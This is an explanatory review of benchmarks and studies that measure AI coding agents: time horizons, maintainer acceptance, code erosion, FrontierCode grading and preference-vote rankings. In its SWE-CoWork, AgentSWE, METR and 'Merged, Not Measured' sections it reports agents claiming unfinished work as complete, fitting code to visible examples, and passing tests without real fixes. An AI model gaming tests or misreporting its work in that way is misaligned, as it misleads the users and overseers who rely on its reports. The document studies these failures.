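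Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. Each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half, and 16 tasks were not passed by any agent. With one attempt at each task, the margin of error on Opus's result is about 14 percentage points either way. Memorisation is less of a concern here than in MirrorCode, because on a task like the video one, even an exact copy of the original code would be too slow to pass.

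New code can pass the tests and still be worse in some ways. One task asked for a circuit that decides which waiting packet a network device sends next. Opus 5.5 moved all the circuit's counters out of memory into faster storage, and its design had the shortest clock period of all. But it took up more of the chip than any other passing design on the largest test, and it can't handle queues as large as the original was built for, neither of which the tests measured.

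A program can fail a task and still improve on the original in some ways. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every clip and, on average, closer to the result of the full calculation, but it failed because the image quality fell short in two clips. Whether this version is worse than the original depends on what the user needs, and Mang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report such drawbacks alongside the pass.

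The agents could edit only the files that had contained the paper's contribution. These results are strong evidence that models can write difficult code that works, but they provide little evidence about how large a program a model can manage.

### How long a task can a model complete?

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the size of a task by the hours a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed, then has each model try every task six times. Reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating and correct their scores.

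METR then fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. Its horizon is 4 hours for 50% reliability but only 1 hour for 80%, so a user who needs dependable results should look at the shorter figure.

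The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

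Later models reached much longer horizons. Cotra (2026) gives figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

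METR responded in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

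Progress may also have accelerated. Cotra puts the trend from 2019 to 2025 at slightly less than two doublings of the horizon a year, or a little under a factor of four. Newsroom America gives a doubling every four months, or a factor of eight a year. The newest data points don't show which is closer to the present rate, because an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is compatible with anything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold increase.

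Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Such an error would shift the horizons of old and new models together, so it would hardly affect the growth rate. Counting the people who tried a task and failed lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%.

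*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor always represents the same amount of progress. In data on 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger one. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which was all above 30 minutes.

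### Work without an automatic check

The main criticism of the time horizon is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph to suggest that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but might take someone who knew the project much less. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole piece of work than when it was scored automatically.

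Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples overstate the case against METR because the projected horizons were estimated from each model's score on a general benchmark index, rather than measured by METR. Some of the gap may be due to that conversion. One would still expect a large gap if real work is messier than METR's tasks.

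Progress is likely to be uneven, because tests give reinforcement learning an easy way to score code, but there is no equally easy way to score whether a research plan was a good idea, which may take months to become clear. METR's November update therefore included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

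MirrorCode and the video games are at the favourable end of this range, because checking the original program settles any question about what the copy should do, immediately and without error. Most programmers have to ask other people what their program should do.

### Most of the tests, few of the assignments

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark that puts coding agents in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments uses a different real project and comes with 26 simulated colleagues, who have their own duties and know only part of what the agent needs. The agent starts with a note of just over 200 words, and the important requirements are spread over six colleagues on average (KIberblick, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, 2026). The agent has to ask the right people, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and hand it over with a report.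 Private tests then check the result.

Lordwind (2026), in *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач*, reports that the two leading models on the SWE-CoWork benchmark, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests for the new work. But GPT-6 Astra completed only 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 only 7. No other model completed more than 1% of them.

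A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose an assignment has six requirements and an agent has the same chance of meeting each one, whatever happens with the others. Its chance of meeting all six is that chance multiplied by itself six times:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all six |
|---|---|
| 63% | 6% |
| 79% | 24% |
| 89% | 50% |
| 95% | 74% |
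| 98% | 89% |

An agent that meets 63% of requirements would complete about 6% of its assignments, close to what the leading agents managed. It would need to meet 89% of requirements to complete half of its assignments.

The calculation assumes that the requirements are independent, which they probably aren't. It also treats a share of tests as a share of requirements, although one requirement can have several tests. An experiment in SWE-CoWork shows that the calculation is incomplete. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, its share of tests passed rose by about 16 points, to roughly 79%. According to the table, its share of assignments completed should have risen from 6% to 24%, but that share did not rise.

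One possible explanation is that most assignments contain something the agents get wrong even after being told about it. If an agent always failed one particular requirement out of six, better information could help it meet five requirements instead of three, but it still wouldn't complete the assignment. An unfair hidden test, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, would have the same effect.

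The 16-point gain in the experiment means that missing information had been causing many of the failures, so Lordwind goes too far in concluding that the agents understand the task but can't do it. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents did not follow up when a colleague promised to answer later.

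Agents also reported work as finished when it wasn't. Of the requirements they listed as completed, 31% failed their tests. Lordwind calls this lying, though an agent that hadn't checked its work properly would write the same report. Either way, the report makes the code look better than it is.

*AgentSWE* (2026) found the same behaviour when coding agents had to build or improve other agents. The coding agents fitted their work to the examples they could see, delivered software that looked complete but didn't work, and claimed to have finished tasks when their own records showed otherwise. When the job was to optimise an existing agent, no coding agent closed more than 5% of the remaining distance to the target on average.

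Some models can complete long assignments that involve many colleagues. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with 15 colleagues, a company handbook and new events that arrived during the day. A day counted as completed only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the models stayed below 20%. The tasks were office work, not software development, so these results can't be compared directly with the 8% in SWE-CoWork. But they make it less likely that coordination alone makes the coding agents fail.

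Feedback may explain much of the difference between MirrorCode and SWE-CoWork. An agent rebuilding gotree can compare any output with the original and find its own mistakes. In SWE-CoWork the tests are private, so the agent has to work out what would count as finished and then check that it got there. Complete requirements help it work out what counts as finished, but they don't help it check the result.

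### Extending their own code

Programs usually have to be extended after they are finished, because their users want more from them. Most benchmarks don't test this, because they score each answer only once. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code. ("Slop" is slang for code produced in bulk at low quality.) The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier reasoning.

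In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The second stage adds two more programming languages, the third searches by code structure, the fourth automatic corrections, and the fifth three more languages. Two first versions could pass the same tests, but an agent that wrote its version around Python has to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the fifth, while one that separated the search from the details of each language has much less to change.

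Orlanski and colleagues measured the structure of the code as well as its correctness. Their first measure, *erosion*, shows how far the program's complexity has collected in a few overgrown functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the separate paths through a function, which rises with every "if" and loop. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

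Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions whose complexity is above 10. If a program has one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines, and two functions of complexity 5 and 25 lines each, the weights (complexity times the square root of the number of lines) are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 200/250, or 0.80. Splitting the large function into five pieces of complexity 4 would reduce erosion to zero without changing what the program does.

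The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing.

No agent completed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, produced fully correct code at 14.8% of the stages. Fully correct code must also pass all the tests from earlier stages, so an early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed the central tests for the new stage at 66.8% of the stages. Across all the models, the share of stages that passed these central tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

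The structure of the code also declined. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop and written nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options. This would not make a test fail, but a maintainer might object to it.

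These are averages over all the stages for successive models from two companies, with human-written projects for comparison:

| Source of code | Stages fully correct | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
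| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 473 open-source Python projects | Not tested | 0.34 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's newer models wrote markedly cleaner code than its older ones, but Anthropic's did not. Orlanski and colleagues still found similar downward trends in models from both companies. A model can write cleaner code on average because it starts from a better position, even if its code gets worse just as fast. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so models from late 2026 may do better.

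The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers chose many of the 137 patterns because they had seen agents write that way, and a list of typical human faults might have given a different result. The measure of erosion doesn't have this problem, and the gap is still wide on that measure. The researchers also estimated that erosion grows about five times as fast in agents' code as in people's, but this is less certain because they compared a stage of the benchmark with a sampled change from a project's history, and these may involve very different amounts of work.

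Instructions can make the code cleaner. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. Its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. But the share of fully correct stages also fell, from 14.8% (29 stages) to 9.2% (18 stages). Some of that drop may be chance, since stages of the same problem tend to fail together, and GPT-5.3 Codex's share did not fall with the same instructions. None of the three models given the list produced more fully correct stages with it.

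## Would the people who maintain a project accept the code?

Orlanski and colleagues counted duplicated lines and overgrown functions, but in an established project the maintainers decide whether code is good enough to keep. In March 2026 METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches that models from 2024 and 2025 had written and that had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Even after METR adjusted for how strict reviewers are, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The best evidence on newer models comes from FrontierCode, which Cognition built from maintainers' written criteria.

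### A blind review of 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing framework pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

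METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review it as they would any other. METR did not tell them who or what had written the patch, though a maintainer might sometimes have guessed from the style. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

Of the 296 patches written by models, 265 passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31 to check its assumption that maintainers would also reject any patch that failed the tests. Those 31 patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests wrongly rejected valid work on only one task. But OpenAI found that flawed tests were more common than that, and METR did not pick the 31 patches at random. When METR corrected for the error rate it observed, its results changed little.

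Some of the arrangements favoured the models. METR deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The automatic checks that the maintainers normally rely on don't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

### Why 34% counts as 50%

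Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their projects' past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these rejections were probably about finishing touches that reviewers disagree about.

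METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that baseline:

adjusted acceptance = raw acceptance / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, because they accept its patches half as often as human patches known to be good enough.

On this scale the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their acceptance rates on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps follow from simple algebra. If p is the average pass rate and a is the average raw acceptance rate, then

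p − a = 34.9

p − a/0.68 = 24.2

which gives a pass rate of about 58%, a raw acceptance rate of about 23% and an adjusted rate of about 33%. Someone who took the benchmark score to be the share of bugs that an agent could fix to a maintainer's satisfaction would have been much too optimistic on either measure.

The baseline is an estimate from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's standard error doesn't include. The gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have made the baseline too high and the gap too wide. Only a much larger error would make the gap disappear.

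### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. The most serious was that the patch passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Other patches fixed the bug but broke something else. The mildest common reason was poor code quality, which covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more of the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers accepted more of its patches. But they also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug, so part of its gain in benchmark score didn't reflect working fixes. The acceptance rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but Opus 4's patches had only quality problems on many tasks where the older model would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on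 quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon for passing the tests | Horizon for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

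The tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length, so these figures involve a lot of extrapolation. METR is confident only that horizons based on tests are much too long, and draws no conclusion about how fast the horizons in either column are growing.

METR's most important caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually revise and resubmit a change after reviewers comment on it, and the human patches in the baseline were the versions that projects had finally merged. The study therefore doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. SlopCodeBench partly supports this, since giving GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid made its code much cleaner, though no more often correct.

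The study also covers only one benchmark and one way of running the agents. Open-source projects' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code.

### Is acceptance rising more slowly than test scores?

If models were only learning to satisfy tests, their test scores would rise while the share of their code that maintainers accept stayed flat. METR fitted a straight line to each measure against the models' release dates. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference is not significant by the usual threshold, and METR calls it weak evidence.

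The same algebra as before gives increases of about 28 points a year in test scores and about 18 in adjusted acceptance. So even if the difference is real, acceptance by maintainers still rose about two thirds as fast as test scores.

The size of the difference depends heavily on what goes into it:

| Data | How much faster test scores rose, in points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
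| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

METR left GPT-5 out of one version because it did not lead the benchmark when it came out. In scikit-learn, acceptance appears to have risen faster than test scores. Test scores were well above acceptance in all three projects, so that gap is much more dependable than any difference in how fast the two rose.

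### The argument that nothing improved

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a more radical conclusion from METR's data, that acceptance rates seem to have jumped around the end of 2024 and then stayed level.

The author tested this with leave-one-out cross-validation. Take the acceptance rates of the five models and hide one. Fit a rising line to the other four, use it to predict the hidden one, and square the error. Do this for each model in turn and average the squared errors. Then repeat the whole procedure with a step and with a constant. The post calls the result a Brier score, and lower is better. The square root gives a typical error in percentage points:

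| Pattern | Brier score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step, then level | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The constant predicted best, and the post concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

The calculation is reasonable, but five data points are too few to support that conclusion. When the first or last model is hidden, the line has to extend beyond the other four, and a small error in any of their rates changes its slope. The constant avoids this problem because it has no slope. Suppose five models come out at even intervals, and their measured rates scatter around a truly rising line by about 8 points, which is roughly what the Brier scores suggest. On average, the constant will still predict the hidden rates better unless the true rise over the whole period is more than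 about 14 points. Average raw acceptance was only about 23%, so models could have improved a great deal without the line predicting better than the constant.

The five models are also an odd set for measuring a trend. Three are Sonnets, Anthropic's middle tier, and one is an Opus, from the tier above. The other, GPT-5, is from OpenAI and was the fourth released. Its poor marks for code quality pull the trend line down near the end, which reflects how GPT-5 differed from Anthropic's models more than it reflects progress over time.

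Acceptance is also a coarse measure, because a patch with one remaining fault counts the same as a patch with five. Progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was mostly of the kind this measure misses. But this can't fully explain the slow growth, because METR found about the same gap and difference in trend under a more lenient standard, which counted any patch that passed the tests and that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

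Finally, the newest model in the data is from September 2025. The flat period the author noticed runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about seven months, and there is no data for the rest of the "year". The post's postscript mentions reports of a jump in ability with later models, but the author was unconvinced because people had said the same throughout 2025 and nobody had since measured acceptance as carefully. These are fair reasons to want newer data, but they aren't evidence that models had stopped improving.

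### Writing the maintainer's objections down in advance

Reviewing every patch by hand is slow, and maintainers would have to start again with each new model. FrontierCode avoids this by having maintainers write down their requirements once (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). More than 20 open-source developers drew the tasks from 36 projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short request and the project's guidelines on testing and style, much as a human contributor would.

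The grading covers most of what a reviewer would look at:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does the change do what the request asked? | Hidden tests |
| Does the rest of the project still build and work? | The project's own commands |
| Are the agent's tests any good? | Run them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the change touch only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model judge |
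| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | A model judge with written instructions |

The third check works because a test written for a bug should fail on the unrepaired code. If it passes there, it would have passed even if the agent had done nothing.

FrontierCode has a language model adjust the hidden tests, or sometimes the application code, to fit the names and wording the agent chose. This should prevent many unfair failures of the kind OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. It also means even the check on behaviour sometimes depends on a model's work.

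Maintainers mark a criterion as a *blocker* if they would refuse to merge a patch that failed it. Examples are correct behaviour and, in some tasks, adequate speed. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, even if it meets criteria worth 95% of the weight. Otherwise its score is the weighted percentage of criteria it meets. No patch can score above 100, so the percentage of patches that clear all the blockers is always at least as high as the average score.

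### Two ways to print a warning

One task comes from jsonschema, a command-line program written in C++. The program printed warnings from many places in its code, and the maintainer wanted all of them to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the channel that programs use for messages about problems. Some warnings are several lines long. Here is a shortened version of what the maintainer wanted:

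```
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same two lines in the same place, and no test of the program's output could distinguish them. But the second version relies on `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` writing to the same place. If someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of this warning would go to the file and the second would still appear on the screen. Preventing such inconsistencies is a large part of why the function exists. The maintainer made this problem a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patches scored zero.

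The objection is valid, but the score is harsh. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would probably leave a comment, and the agent could fix the problem in a minute. FrontierCode, like METR's study, doesn't let the agent revise its code after review. A low FrontierCode score therefore means that few first submissions were good enough, but it gives little indication of how much work remains.

### Newer models on version 1.1

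Cognition has revised FrontierCode twice. Anthropic's June figures, including 34.3% for Opus 4.8, came from version 1.0. Version 1.1 also bases its main score on the 100 hardest tasks, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version gives zero to runs in which the agent consulted online sources containing the solution. The score is the average of five runs on each task, at the model's best reasoning setting.

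Version 1.1 has scores for successive models from several product lines. These come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and from LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, which took most of its figures from Cognition's data file:

| Product line | Earlier model | Later model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Opus 5: 53.4% | Opus 5.5: 54.6% | +1.2 |
| GPT Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: 47.5% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 50.2% | +2.7 |
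| Gemini Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 34.4% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 41.2% | +6.8 |
| Grok | Grok 4.6: 48.0% | Grok 4.7: 47.6% | −0.4 |
| Cognition SWE | SWE-1.7: 42.0% | SWE-2: 50.0% | +8.0 |

Four of the five lines improved, but the leading models barely did. Opus 5.5 scored 1.2 points higher in early October than Opus 5 did in July, and a gain that small on 100 tasks could easily be chance. Three months is a short time even in this field, so the table is poor evidence of a plateau. It also gives little support to the expectation that each release will obviously improve code quality.

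More reasoning did not always help either. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, while GPT-6 Astra reached its 53.3% at maximum effort.

### A harder version, and why the scores don't join up

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version on 27 October. Its tasks come from 55% more projects than in version 1.0 and include security patches and speed improvements. They have 43% more blockers. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

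Cognition also put more weight on what it calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent could work out from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both.

Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
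|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The models were the same, so the drops reflect the harder benchmark. Scores from different versions of the benchmark therefore can't be compared directly. Someone who ignored the versions would see Opus 4.8 at 34.3%, Opus 5 at 53.4% and Opus 5.5 at 45.5%, and could conclude that Anthropic's models improved sharply in the summer of 2026 and then got worse. There is also no simple way to convert scores between versions, because the drops range from 9 points to more than 26.

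Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are much further ahead on version 2.0 than on version 1.1. They also led ExpertCrowd-SWE, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash far behind, which makes it less likely that Cognition's criteria alone explain the wider gaps. However, Vrdoljak and colleagues found that the two leaders' scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, so which model a maintainer would prefer depends a good deal on the task.

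### Cognition's interests and the maintainers' taste

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, launched its SWE-2 model in September. The main selling point was a score within one point of Fable 5.1's on FrontierCode 1.1, at a 64% lower cost. Seven weeks later, SWE-2 scored 23.9% on the harder version 2.0. Cognition had built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2's score fell so far mainly because Kimi K3's did. Cognition's own figures suggest that it hadn't tuned SWE-2 to the old version, since the further training added 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0.

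Cognition also deserves some credit for publishing a benchmark on which its own model does badly. But it keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't judge whether the criteria are fair. Epoch AI and LLM Reference list the scores, but they copied them from Cognition, so their listings don't independently confirm the results. Lu and colleagues' claim of an 81% reduction in errors is also hard to interpret, because in one place it refers to wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another to all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks.

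Fixing the criteria in advance holds every model to the same requirements, which removes one source of noise that METR had to correct for. The criteria still depend on a maintainer's taste. One maintainer may decide that the two-channel warning is a blocker, when another might have merged the code and tidied it up later. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such criteria is inherently subjective. To keep them from being too narrow, each task's author tries to write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and loosens the criteria if that solution fails. The author also tries to pass with bad work, as a lazy programmer might.

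FrontierCode also has no published human baseline. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. Many of the changes behind FrontierCode's tasks might also have failed its criteria. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding edge cases that the original had missed. Until someone measures how often skilled people pass, a reader can't tell how far 45.5% is from the standard of ordinary professional work.

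### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

Agents also submit changes to real projects, where they or their users can respond to comments. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by agents. Maintainers merged about 71% of them. The rate was 83% for OpenAI's Codex, 59% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 43% for GitHub's Copilot. Maintainers merged 84% of changes to documentation, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make code faster.

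These rates are much higher than the 23% in METR's study, probably partly because there was a chance to revise. But the rates are not comparable, because a developer can discard an agent's bad work before anyone else sees it, and many of the changes were easier than repairing scikit-learn. The differences between products are also a poor guide to quality. Codex made nearly two thirds of the pull requests, and people may use it for different jobs than the other products.

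Maintainers may also judge code differently when they know an agent wrote it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at files that describe how to set up servers and networks. Within the same project, maintainers merged a smaller share of the pull requests that openly came from agents, for nearly every type of change. This gap did not appear when developers had used an agent without saying so. Reviewers may have been harder on work they knew came from an agent, or developers may have supervised the undisclosed work more closely. Either possibility is a good reason for METR to have hidden who wrote the code.

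Maintainers can also accept code that doesn't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which agents claimed to have fixed a speed problem. Of the 30 merged changes the researchers measured, nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower. Many of these fixes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code. FrontierCode's rule that an agent's tests must fail on the old code is meant to catch such tests.

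Faults often appear only after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a change would later need a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes had needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would have. The agent that wrote the change also supplied about 70% of the fixes, which spared people much of the repair work. At the time of the merge, the changes that would later need fixing looked almost the same as the ones that wouldn't.

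## Do people who judge by looking choose the output that works?

Maintainers read a change before they accept it, but most people who compare models look at two finished results side by side and pick the one they like better. This choice is called a *preference vote*. Public comparison sites collect hundreds of thousands of these votes and use them to rank models. The votes would be an easy substitute for testing if people usually picked the output that works.

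### From votes to ratings

Arena, a company formerly called LMArena, runs the largest of these sites. Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, in *WebDev Arena*, describe its first test of web design: a user types a prompt, two models each build a web application from it, and people vote for one of the two. The site then gives every model a rating, R. For two models A and B, the ratings predict

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

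If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 64%, so A should win about 64 votes out of 100. Other leads work out as follows:

| Lead in points | Share of votes won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, the site calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the ratings that best fit the results of all the match-ups. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change the predicted result of any match-up.

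The formula does not account for correctness. Suppose model A builds better-looking pages than model B, and voters who notice no fault prefer A's page 70% of the time. Suppose also that a fifth of A's pages are broken, while all of B's pages work. If voters never notice the broken pages, A wins 70% of the votes and leads by 147 points. If they notice every broken page and always vote against it, A still wins 56% and leads by 42 points. A model can therefore top a ranking with less reliable work even when voters notice every fault.

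### What Arena's voters see

When WebDev Arena began, it showed the two running applications side by side, as Willison described in *WebDev Arena*. The instructions sent to every model described it as "also a great UI/UX designer", so looks were part of the assignment from the start.

LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes the replacement, Code Arena. Models now work as agents that create and edit files over many steps. Voters can try the application in a live preview and read its source code. They then make a single choice based on whether the application works, how easy it is to use, how closely it follows the request, and its design and taste. By July 2026, users could also ask for applications with databases and other back-end components, according to Arena (2026).

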